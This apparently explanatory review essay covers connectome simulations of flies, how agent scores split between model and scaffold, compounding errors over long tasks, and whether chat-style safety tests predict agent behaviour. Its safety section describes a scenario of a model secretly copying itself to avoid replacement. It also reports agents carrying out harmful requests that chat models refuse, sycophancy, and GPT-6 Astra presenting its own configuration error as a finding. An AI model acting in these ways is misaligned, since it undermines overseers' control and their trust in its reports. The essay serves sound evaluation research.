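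The brain model controls the body through a few of its neurons. Two steer, one sets the walking speed, and others start grooming or feeding. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, turn these commands into leg movements. Eon compares this to predicting where a car will go from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without simulating the engine. The comparison is fair, but much of what looks lifelike in the video, including the stepping, comes from the controllers.

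The company was open about most of this. It says it chose the links between neurons and movements "somewhat arbitrarily" by hand, that vision was largely "decorative", and that the fly has almost no learning, hunger or other internal states. It also says the demonstration does not prove that structure alone can reproduce everything a fly does. But it did not report what would happen with a different connectome.

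About two weeks later, a team led by the biologist Bing Wen Brunton released a "digital sphinx", described in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. The team connected a simulation of the worm's connectome to a virtual fly body. They then used deep reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to teach another network to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The virtual body walked convincingly like a fly, although worms have no legs. The trained network had learned to walk and needed only sufficiently varied activity from the connectome. The neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga told The Transmitter that a random network might also have produced a walking fly if Eon had connected it to the body in the same way.

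The problem can be put as a rule for updating odds. Suppose that we want to know whether an animal's particular wiring matters for a behaviour, and we see a simulation produce it. Then

odds afterwards = odds before × P(behaviour | real wiring) / P(behaviour | random wiring).

If a trained interface makes almost any network walk, both probabilities are close to 1, and even very good walking barely changes the odds. A rewired control measures the denominator of the fraction, which is the probability of success with the wrong wiring. In Minnick and colleagues' arenas, all 20 intact flies found at least 27 sources and none of the 20 rewired ones did. The true rate for rewired flies could still be as high as about 14%, so the result multiplies the odds by roughly seven or more.

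If researchers train the interface on the real connectome, a fair control also requires training it again for the rewired one. Otherwise, the rewired network might fail only because the interface doesn't fit it. Minnick and colleagues did not train their interface, but they scaled the valence to the intact network's output.

Outperforming even a fair control shows only that the wiring matters, not that the simulation works as the brain does. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which matches a system's outputs, from an emulation, which also reproduces their internal causes. Minnick and colleagues' simulated flies outperformed their rewired controls even though two thirds of the simulated flies' Kenyon cells fired at every odour, an error the researchers found by comparing the cells with recordings from living flies.

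## How much of an agent's ability comes from its language model?

Minnick and colleagues measured how much a fly's wiring mattered by rewiring its network while keeping the same simulated body. Researchers can study agents similarly, by running different models in one scaffold or one model in different scaffolds. This is much easier than simulating a fly, and public leaderboards list hundreds of combinations of models and scaffolds.

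In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent's performance is a property of its model and scaffold together. In one sense this has to be true, since a model can act only through a scaffold. Neither supplies a fixed share of the agent's ability, just as neither width nor height supplies a fixed share of a rectangle's area. But researchers can estimate how much of the variation in agents' scores comes from the model, the scaffold, and the particular pairing of the two.

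### Dividing up the differences between scores

Suppose we run two models in each of two scaffolds and record the percentage of tasks they solve (the numbers are invented):

| | Scaffold X | Scaffold Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 50 | 45 |
| Model B | 60 | 70 | 65 |

The four scores average 55. Model B's average is 10 points above that and model A's is 10 below, while scaffold Y's is 5 above and scaffold X's is 5 below. Adding these effects to the overall average reproduces every score exactly, so the pairing of model and scaffold has no additional effect. For example, model B in scaffold Y scores 55 + 10 + 5 = 70.

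To get the model's and the scaffold's shares of the variation, we square each one's effect on each score and add the four squares. The model contributes 4 × 10² = 400 and the scaffold 4 × 5² = 100, so the model's share is 80% and the scaffold's is 20%.

Now swap the two scores in scaffold Y:

| | Scaffold X | Scaffold Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 70 | 55 |
| Model B | 60 | 50 | 55 |

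Model B scores 20 points higher than model A in scaffold X and 20 points lower in scaffold Y. Both models average 55, so the model's share of the variation in scores drops to zero, even though switching models still changes the score in either scaffold. The scaffold's share stays at 20%. The other 80% comes from the pairing of model and scaffold, because every score is now 10 points away from what adding their separate effects would give.

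The pairing term determines whether we can predict the score of a combination that nobody has tried. Suppose we know every score except model B's in scaffold Y. We can estimate it by adding model A's gain from moving from X to Y to model B's score of 60 in X. Before the swap, this gives 60 + 10 = 70, which is correct. After the swap, it gives 60 + 30 = 90, but the true score is 50.

### Why studies disagree about the model's share

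Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed 166 runs of coding agents from the public leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark consists of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, and an agent solves one if its changes to the code pass tests that it cannot see. Bulut took the formula for capability from the theory of human testing and split ability into three parts:

P = σ(model + scaffold + pairing − difficulty),

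where P is the chance that an agent solves a task. Unlike adding percentages, this can never predict that an agent will solve 110% of its tasks. Bulut applied the same method to 143 runs on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks that agents carry out in a computer terminal.

Two other teams ran their own experiments. In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) ran five models in each of five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each, for 8,025 episodes in total. The repeats let them separate the effect of a pairing from chance differences between runs. Bulut's pairing term combines the two. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) chose three models with very similar scores on a coding leaderboard and ran each in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The last row below comes from applying the arithmetic of the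 invented tables to their nine scores.

| Agents compared | Model | Scaffold | Pairing | Run to run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 166 runs on SWE-bench Verified (Bulut) | 53% | 38% | 9% | Part of pairing |
| The 35 of those runs whose models and scaffolds overlap (Bulut) | 81% | 14% | 5% | Part of pairing |
| 143 runs on Terminal-Bench 2.0 (Bulut) | 88% | 8% | 4% | Part of pairing |
| Five models in five scaffolds on medical tasks (Wang and colleagues) | 58% | 12% | 12% | 18% |
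| Three closely matched models in three scaffolds (Zhang and colleagues) | 3% | 88% | 9% | Part of pairing |

The top two rows come from the same leaderboard. In the full set, 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold, and 39 of the 65 scaffolds appear with only one model. If a company runs its own model only in its own scaffold and scores well, the data cannot show how much each contributed, so the statistical method's estimate of their contributions depends largely on its assumptions. Bulut therefore also analysed a subset of 35 runs, in which every model appears in at least two scaffolds and every scaffold with at least two models.

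The scaffold's share fell from 38% to 14% in this smaller set, mostly because the differences between models grew. The variance due to models tripled, from 1.66 to 5.11, while the variance due to scaffolds fell only from 1.19 to 0.85. The overlapping models may actually be more varied, or the full data may blur the differences between models. With only ten models and ten scaffolds, the shares are very uncertain. The 95% intervals are 54% to 93% for the model, 2% to 39% for the scaffold and 2% to 14% for the pairing, so the scaffold's interval still includes the 38% from the full set. The Terminal-Bench data overlap much more, and the model's interval there is narrower, at 82% to 93%.

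In the overlapping set, if an average agent would solve a task half the time, a model one standard deviation better than average would raise the chance of success to about 91%. A scaffold one standard deviation better would raise it to 72%, and an equally favourable pairing of model and scaffold would raise it to 64%. A scaffold can therefore matter a lot even when it accounts for only 14% of the variance.

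The 88% for scaffolds in the last row reflects how Zhang and colleagues chose what to compare. They picked models because they scored alike, and scaffolds because they differed, from one with no retries or checks to one with both. Their result can help someone choose between near-equal models, and it does not conflict with Bulut's because his covers models of very different strength. They also report that the ranking of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons between scaffolds, but three of those reversals depend on a gap of half a percentage point, or one attempt out of 200.

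How much each part contributes also depends on the kind of task. When Wang and colleagues' agents had to find facts in long patient histories, the scaffold and its pairing with the model together accounted for 40% of the variation, compared with about a quarter overall. In clinical data workflows, where agents rarely succeeded, chance differences between runs accounted for 40%, slightly more than the model did.

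### What a scaffold can do to one model

Shares of variance can hide very large effects on particular models. Zhang and colleagues cite results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which ran several models in two scaffolds on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the tasks in SWE-Agent, a scaffold built for coding, but 34% in a general-purpose one. GPT-5 dropped from 46% to 12%, and the gap for o4-mini was nearly 48 points.

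Scaffolds like these differ in many ways at once. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compares five models in three scaffolds under more controlled conditions, using 139 questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. The largest gap between scaffolds was for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions. It got 56% right in a simple loop of reasoning and acting, and 84% in a scaffold that divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. These figures leave out attempts that hit a software fault, and counting those as failures halves the gap to 14 points. The simple loop also had a different web tool and no text editor, so the gap is partly due to tools. GPT-5.5 had a gap of only 6 points on the same questions.

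Wang and colleagues found that, on clinical calculations and searches of patient histories, scaffolds usually differed more in how often the agent delivered an answer than in how often its answers were right. On questions that the agent answered in every scaffold, a model's average score typically varied by 2 to 6 percentage points between scaffolds. The proportion of questions answered varied by as much as 54 points.

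In one experiment, the agent had to find its tools through a search function. In 95 of 96 episodes on the calculation tasks, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B found the tools it needed but called them directly by name, although the scaffold accepted calls only through a special command. The agent eventually did as well as before, but processed three times as much text. Testing whether the model can do clinical calculations would not have revealed the problem, because it lay in how the model and scaffold were connected.

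The same part of a scaffold can also help in one setting and hurt in another. Many scaffolds summarise the earlier steps of a long run to keep the model's input within its length limit. When Wang and colleagues switched this off under a tight limit, the same model's success on web tasks fell from 44% to about 5%, because most runs exceeded the limit. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added a similar feature to a minimal scaffold for agents that write whole programs. Scores fell by 4 to 5 points, probably because the summaries left out requirements that the agents needed later.

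### Do better models need their scaffolds less?

On some tasks, scaffolds matter less as models improve, as we would expect if they mainly make up for models' weaknesses. Hu and colleagues found that on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 13.6 points higher with OpenHands, a fuller scaffold, than with the minimal mini-SWE-agent, while Claude 4 Sonnet scored only 5.5 points higher. In their own tests on a different set of software issues, the gain from a full commercial-style scaffold fell from about 6 points for the weakest of five Qwen models to 2.7 for the strongest. But among DeepSeek models, the weakest gained little, the middle ones gained more, and the strongest gained only 0.6 points.

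When agents had to write a whole program from scratch, however, weaker models got no consistent benefit from the fuller scaffold, while the strongest Qwen and DeepSeek models gained 8.8 and 7.3 points. Hu and colleagues suggest that a complex scaffold compensates for a weak model on routine repairs, but that only a strong model can make use of one on open-ended work. They also note that developers may have trained recent models specifically on repair tasks. If so, the shrinking gains on those tasks would be weak evidence of how much these models depend on scaffolds elsewhere.

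Starace predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold, but this held only on the easier questions. With faulty attempts excluded, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds on those questions was 25 points for the small Claude model, 13 for the medium and 3 for the large. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. So far, better models have made scaffolds less important mainly on easier or more familiar tasks.

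### Forecasting agents' scores from tests of models

All these results come from running complete agents. It would be cheaper to test a model alone and predict from the results how well agents built on it will do.

Ruan and colleagues laid the groundwork in 2024 with observational scaling laws. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) explain in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a single weighted total of benchmark scores captures about 80% of the variation between models. This total can serve as a measure of general capability, and an S-shaped curve converts it into a forecast of a model's score on another benchmark.

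Pimpale and colleagues used a similar method to forecast the scores of leading agents. Their measure of capability was a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models and choose the better one. They forecast in two steps:

rating = c × release date + d
score = σ(e × rating + f),

where c, d, e and f are constants fitted to earlier models. To check the method, they fitted it to older models and forecast the scores of newer ones. The typical error was about 9.5 percentage points. But the six benchmarks in this check consist of questions for a model alone, so it did not test the step from model to agent.

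For that step, they needed some results from complete agents, and those results depended heavily on the scaffold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in their own simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one. They therefore forecast two scores for January 2026, 54% for the best model in a simple scaffold and 87% for the best agent overall.

Later results suggest that the lower forecast was too low and the higher one too high. Hu and colleagues list a score of 67.6% for Claude 4 Opus, released in May 2025, in the minimal mini-SWE-agent scaffold. The best of Bulut's 166 runs, which teams submitted up to September 2026, solved 79.2%. Neither comparison is exact, because Pimpale and colleagues did not use mini-SWE-agent, and companies do not submit all their best results to the leaderboard. Still, the forecasts implied a 33-point gap between the best scaffolds and a simple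 one, whereas these public scores differ by 12 points or less. Pimpale and colleagues had extrapolated the two kinds of scaffold separately, and the gap between them narrowed faster than expected.

Forecasting which model will do better is easier than forecasting its exact score. Starace cites a 2026 study by Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds and eight benchmarks, in which changing the scaffold made predicted scores less accurate but left the rankings stable. Bulut found something similar on Terminal-Bench, where the ability of 25 models, estimated from some scaffolds, had a correlation of 0.95 with their ability in a scaffold left out of the estimate.

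### Two models with nearly the same benchmark scores

Rankings are less helpful when two models are close. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on this index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. But GPT-6 Astra set a record on the mathematics benchmarks, while Fable 5.1 led on software engineering by 167 to 164.

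Epoch AI also tests models on its own staff's work, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research projects. It grades the results by the standards it applies to employees, and a score of 100% would mean it could hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both averaged 65%, so the two models, which nearly tied on the index, also performed similarly on real work.

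In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the successors of these two, which lead the index. None met Epoch's standard for employees, so even the highest scores on the index did not mean that a model could do this work unaided.

Hong and colleagues say that work scoring 65% would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' outputs too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A benchmark made up only of well-defined questions gives a model little opportunity to make this kind of mistake.

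### Predicting an agent that nobody has run

A company that wants to put a new model into its existing scaffold may already have results for that model in other scaffolds and for its own scaffold with other models. Bulut tested how well such results predict the score of a new combination by hiding some runs and predicting their scores. If both the model and the scaffold had appeared in other combinations, the predictions were off by an average of 7.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 4.1 on Terminal-Bench. Averaging the model's scores in other scaffolds did about as well, with errors of 7.2 and 4.9 points. If only the model or only the scaffold had appeared before, the error was about 11 points on both benchmarks.

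For capability, this is accurate enough to rule out a much weaker model but not to choose among the leading ones. Scores on SWE-bench Verified range from under 1% to 79%, whereas Zhang and colleagues report that six leading models in the same scaffold scored within 4.9 points of each other on SWE-bench Pro, a related benchmark.

Testing the new agent is more reliable and need not take long. Bulut simulated a short test in which the choice of each task depends on how the agent has done so far, as in some computerised exams for people. After 25 tasks, the estimate differed from the agent's score on all 500 by an average of 3.2 points. Choosing suitable tasks requires knowing how difficult each one is, which Bulut estimated from other agents' results.

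## Does success on single steps predict success on long tasks?

Bulut could estimate an agent's score on 500 tasks from just 25 because the tasks are separate, so an agent that fails one can still pass the next. In a long task, each step usually depends on earlier ones, and a single mistake may ruin the result. Here the parts are successive steps, and what we want to predict is whether an agent completes all of them.

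### Multiplying the steps

Suppose that each step succeeds with probability p, whatever happened before it, and that any failure ruins the task. The chance of completing two steps is then p × p, and the chance of completing n steps is

P(n) = pⁿ.

Setting this to one half gives the number of steps that an agent completes half the time:

n₅₀ = ln(0.5)/ln(p) ≈ 0.69/(1 − p).

| Chance that one step succeeds | Chance of completing 100 steps | Steps completed half the time |
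|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | 69 |
| 0.999 | 90% | 693 |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 6,931 |

In 2023 the computer scientist Yann LeCun used this kind of arithmetic on a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". If a model has some chance of going wrong at every step, its chance of still being right shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. Raising a model's accuracy on single steps from 0.99 to 0.999 is a gain of less than one percentage point, but it lets the model complete tasks about ten times as long.

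Single-step tests are a weak basis for predicting success on long tasks. A model that passes 1,000 of them without a failure could still have an error rate of 0.3% per step, which would give it only a 50% chance of completing about 231 steps without an error. A model that can complete 10,000 steps could produce the same test results.

### Catching and repairing errors

The formula assumes that agents never fix their mistakes. If an agent with a per-step accuracy of 0.99 fixes nine in ten of its errors, only one step in 1,000 stays wrong, so its effective accuracy is 0.999. But if its checking also spoils one in every 1,000 correct steps, the error rate roughly doubles, and n₅₀ drops from 693 to about 348.

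A scaffold can also check the work in blocks. If a model has a 0.99 chance of getting each step right, it completes a block of ten steps without error about 90% of the time. Suppose the scaffold tests the result after each block and lets the model redo a failed block once. If the test never misses an error and the second try is independent of the first, the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 91%. The model's accuracy on single steps is the same in both cases, so predicting the outcome also requires knowing how the scaffold checks and retries the work.

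However, a second try is often not independent of the first. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, reports results for an agent built on GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks and failed every time on another third. Trying again would help only with the remaining third.

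### When a model reads its own mistakes

To see whether p stays constant, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Because the model was given both the plan (the words) and the knowledge (the dictionary), it only had to carry out the steps.

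All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. If a model stayed 99% accurate on every turn, it would still have the right total after 69 turns half the time. Yet even the best of the Qwen and Gemma models in this test, Qwen3-32B, had the right total less than half the time within 15 turns. The researchers also scored each turn separately, counting it as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. This accuracy also fell as the task went on, so the models were making new mistakes more often.

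Either the growing length of the input or the mistakes in it could have caused this. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong totals, then measured accuracy on turn 100. With a fully correct record, smaller models still did worse than on turn 1, so length alone lowered their accuracy. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect, but even they did worse as the share of errors in the record rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it arises because training teaches models to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

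Making the models larger did not solve the problem. Telling them to recheck their earlier totals helped Gemma at first, but the rechecking filled the space for input, and accuracy then collapsed. Deleting all but the most recent turns worked better, but this is only possible when the agent doesn't need the older turns, as was the case here. Letting the model reason before it answers worked best. Qwen3 models trained to do this were about as accurate on turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right.

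Reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. Given a long list of words at once, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy. If errors were independent, that accuracy would mean about one uncorrected error per 10,000 steps.

Adding numbers is much simpler than most of what agents do, so Sinha and colleagues also read descriptions of failed runs on three agent benchmarks. They judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. These are rough estimates, since it is often debatable which step in a failed run was wrong, and an agent may repeat a mistake for other reasons.

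As with Wimsatt's amplifiers, testing a part on its own can reveal the problem only if the tester chooses the right inputs, which here must include faulty records.

### The same steps in a longer task

A model may do worse on a step just because the task is longer, even before it has made any mistakes. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) gave chains of simple calculations to Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on. Each step multiplied the previous result by one number and added another, with the numbers taken from two lists in the prompt. Zhao ran 100 problems eight times each in a 24-step version and a 48-step version, which had the same first 24 steps.

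The model got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) of the short version, but in only 573 of 800 runs (72%) of the long one. If every step were equally reliable, we would expect the model to get all 48 steps right in about 76% of runs, which is the square of 87%. Zhao's results imply that it did so in at most 22%.

Most of the effect on the shared steps came from the longer lists of numbers, although they added only 144 tokens (words or pieces of words) to the prompt. The drop was larger for a second model, gpt-oss-20b, which got the first 48 steps right about 32 percentage points less often when the task had 96 steps. Neither model had tools or a scaffold, so these results may not carry over to full agents.

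Asking for steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value at step 24, brought the error rate back to that of a short task. A scaffold could do the same by splitting up long tasks, but it would need a way to verify the intermediate values.

### A half-life for agents

Most real tasks don't come in equal, countable steps. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) instead measures a task's length by how long skilled people take to do it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models at the time, this was a little under an hour. The horizon reflects how hard tasks are for people, not how long the agent runs, since agents usually work several times faster. METR also requires a task to be one connected piece of work, so solving 1,000 separate one-hour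 problems doesn't count as a 1,000-hour task.

These data come from running whole agents on whole tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, asked whether the multiplication rule could nevertheless explain them, with human minutes in place of steps. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, it has a half-life, like a radioactive atom:

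S(t) = 0.5^(t/h),

where S(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, and h is the 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a half chance of doing Monday's work has a quarter chance of doing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The rule predicts that the 80% horizon will be 32% as long as the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it was about 25% as long (15 minutes against 59), which Ord considered within the margin of error. The rule fit people less well. They succeeded half the time on tasks of about 1.5 hours, which implies a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but their actual rate was still above 20%.

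Later analysis counted against the constant rate for agents too. Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve,

S(t) = 0.5^((t/h)^k),

in which the failure rate is constant if k = 1, falls as tasks get longer if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Every model had a k below 1, typically about 0.6, while people had about 0.37. Ord accepted this result in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, the two curves predict:

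| | Constant failure rate (k = 1) | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a 2-hour task | 25% | 35% |
| Success on an 8-hour task | 0.4% | 9% |
| Longest task with 80% success | 19 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Longest task with 99% success | 52 seconds | 3 seconds |

So the constant rate underestimates success on long tasks and overestimates it on short ones. Neither curve is reliable at the extremes. METR uses a third kind of curve, which fits slightly better than Hamilton's and, according to Ord, gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Many uses of agents need at least 99% reliability, and the data aren't enough to determine how long a task an agent can do at that level.

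Human time is also an imperfect substitute for the number of steps. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models, found that difficulty for AI hardly changes as the time a task takes humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes. If the failure rate per minute of human time were constant, an agent that completed 95% of two-minute tasks would complete only 46% of 30-minute ones.

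### Do agents become more reliable as they go?

A mixture of easy and hard tasks could make the failure rate fall over time, even if agents don't make fewer mistakes as they work through a task. Suppose an agent never fails a step in half of all tasks and gets each step right 98% of the time in the other half. Tests of randomly chosen steps would give an accuracy of 99%, so the multiplication rule would predict success on 37% of 100-step tasks and almost no 1,000-step tasks. The agent would actually succeed on 57% and 50%. It soon fails most of the hard tasks, so the tasks still in progress are mostly easy ones, and the average failure rate falls even though the rate within each task is constant.

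Ord had raised this possibility in 2025, and Zhao proved that the curves alone cannot rule it out. METR found that GPT-5 always solved some tasks and never solved others of similar length, which suggests that differences between tasks are large. Repeated runs of the same task help to separate the two explanations, because differences between tasks make the runs succeed or fail together. Zhao used METR's repeated runs to do this and found no evidence that the failure rate falls within a task, and for several of the strongest models it seemed to rise.

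That last result depends on the opening of a long task being as easy as a short task, and Zhao's own experiment shows that this can be false. METR's data record only whether an agent finished, so they can't show whether this condition holds for agents. Checking each run at a few fixed points would help, as long as the tasks share the same opening steps.

### Horizons of more than a day

By November 2026, the best public models had 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons now double about every 3.6 months, down from every seven months in METR's first analysis.

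This is strong evidence against the argument that compounding errors would keep agents to short tasks. Under the multiplication rule, task length has a limit only if the error rate can't fall below some minimum. With a constant failure rate, a one-hour horizon means a 1.2% chance of failure per minute of human work, and a 27-hour horizon means about 0.04%. Models may be making fewer errors, or agents may be repairing more of them. METR tests whole agents, so we can't tell from its scores how much each contributed. But the argument holds only if the rates of error and repair both stay near their 2023 levels, and at least one has changed.

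Compounding still limits reliability. If the two curves in the table also held for an agent with a 27-hour horizon, it would reach 80% success only on tasks of up to about 9 or 4 hours, depending on the curve. The 27-hour figure is also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put this one anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis.

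The 27-hour figure also applies only to tasks with checkable answers, mostly in software. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% success with data from inside two AI companies. Horizons extrapolated from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolation may explain some of that gap, but agents working inside a company also get fewer clear signs that they have made a mistake, and they can't fix errors they don't notice.

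## Do safety tests of a language model carry over to agents built on it?

Tests of a model give a rough forecast of what agents built on it can do. Developers also need to know what those agents will tend to do, such as whether they will break a rule when that is the quickest way to finish a task. The usual evidence comes from published safety benchmarks, most of which question a model that has no tools and nothing to act on.

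### What a questionnaire assumes

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call these tests questionnaire-style assessments. A tester gives the model a short description of a situation, often with a list of possible actions, and asks which action is right or which it would take. The tester combines the answers into a score for safety or ethics. In one published item, the model is a babysitter who can either expose a child to something lethal or keep the child safe and entertained.

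Using that score to predict how an agent will behave requires scaffold-generalization, which means inferring an agent's actions from a model's answers. It also requires situation-generalization, the assumption that behaviour in the tested situations carries over to others. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that agents' behaviour varies too much for a few tests to justify this assumption, though people make it about a car after a few test drives. They mainly criticize scaffold-generalization, which they think other researchers have neglected.

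They argue that answering and acting differ in inputs, outputs, interaction and internal processing. In their example, a model reads in a questionnaire that it works inside an AI company, that an email says a new version will replace it tomorrow, and that it could secretly copy itself. The model must then say whether it would do so. An agent in that position would instead receive lunch plans, a fire-safety policy, gossip about a rival's product and, somewhere among them, a cheerful email about tomorrow's update. It would have to work out that the email concerned its own replacement, and nobody would tell it that copying itself was an option.

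The outputs differ because an agent builds its actions from small steps, each of which may look harmless. The agent also sees how its environment responds to each step and can adjust the next one, whereas a questionnaire usually ends after one answer. The scaffold affects the model's internal processing too, by prompting it to plan and storing information for later.

Scaffold-generalization could still hold if a model responded to a description just as it would to the real situation. That is hard to believe, because models can often tell a test from real use, and their answers change when a tester rewords the question. It could also hold if a model predicted its own behaviour and reported the prediction honestly. But people wrote the text used to train a model before that model existed, so the text contains no record of how it behaves, and later training rewards answers that people like.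 Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young grant that models have some self-knowledge. For example, a model trained to write insecure code can describe that tendency. It is much harder for a model to predict what it would do over many steps, with tools and information that the question leaves out.

Language models usually refuse harmful requests in a chat, but Andriushchenko and colleagues found that agents built on the same models often carry them out. Kumar and colleagues found the same for agents that use a web browser.

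One of Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's arguments is weak. They say that if we could learn a scaffold's effects from a model's answers, developers would have little reason to build scaffolds. But even if we could predict perfectly whether an agent would pay a bill correctly, we would still need the agent to pay it. They also call their evidence preliminary and concede that whether scaffold-generalization holds is an open empirical question.

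### What people say and what they do

People's answers to moral questions can also differ from what they do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite Bostyn and colleagues, who found that people's answers to hypothetical dilemmas about harming one individual to spare several did not predict what they did in a real one. FeldmanHall and colleagues found that people's answers to hypothetical moral problems were further from their actual behaviour when the problems gave less context. Expertise does not seem to close this gap. Professional ethicists vote and answer students' emails about as often as other professors, and return library books less often.

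The comparison with people shows that a fluent, sincere-sounding answer is weak evidence of behaviour until somebody checks. It doesn't establish that models have the same gap between answers and behaviour, since a person may exaggerate to impress an interviewer or lack experience of the situation. Psychologists still use questionnaires, but they compare the results with behaviour, for example by testing whether people who score high on extraversion act in extraverted ways.

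Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young propose a similar check for AI. Researchers would deliberately train some models to have a dangerous tendency, put them in various scaffolds and situations, and see whether the safety test detects it. If the test misses a tendency they trained in, it would be a poor guide to tendencies nobody knows about.

### The same questions in three scaffolds

A simpler experiment is to give a model the same questions with and without a scaffold. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) did this with six models and scored 60,112 answers to questions from four benchmarks. The first tests for social bias, and the second offers common misconceptions as wrong answers. The third tests whether a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones, and the fourth tests for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to believe.

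Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds:

- ReAct, a loop of reasoning and acting, in which the model could use a calculator, a text search within the question and a scratchpad.
- A critic, in which a second call to the same model reviewed the answer for bias, sycophancy and errors, and the model could then revise it.
- Map-reduce, in which the model split the question into smaller ones, answered each in a separate call, and then combined the answers.

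On average, 75.9% of the direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. Gringras had decided in advance that a change of less than 2 percentage points would make no practical difference, and ReAct and the critic both stayed within that limit. So for these two scaffolds, direct tests of the models predicted the average safety score well.

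An average score can stay the same while scores on different kinds of questions change a lot. The critic raised scores on the misconceptions benchmark by 4.1 points, but accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on bias questions where the passage states the answer. The instruction to look for bias probably caused this drop. In a separate experiment with a fixed number of calls, strongly worded instructions to check for bias lowered accuracy on the bias benchmark by between 2 and 22 points in all six models. The models more often replied that they could not tell, even when the passage stated the answer.

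Individual answers were even less stable. Gringras compared 46,354 pairs of direct and scaffolded answers to the same questions, and 14.8% of the pairs differed in whether the answer counted as safe or correct. In one set of factual questions about AI, map-reduce changed the result for 30.9% of the items but moved the average by less than a point. Some answers would probably also change if a model answered the same question twice in the same setup.

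The sycophancy benchmark is the clearest example of how an average can hide variation. The table gives the percentage of answers that were not swayed by the user's opinion, for the five models with usable data.

| Model | Asked directly | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 47.2 | 50.2 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 41.6 | 45.5 | 45.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 41.4 | 37.0 | 30.4 |
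| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 30.0 | 31.8 | 33.4 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0 | 10.8 | 15.6 | 29.8 |

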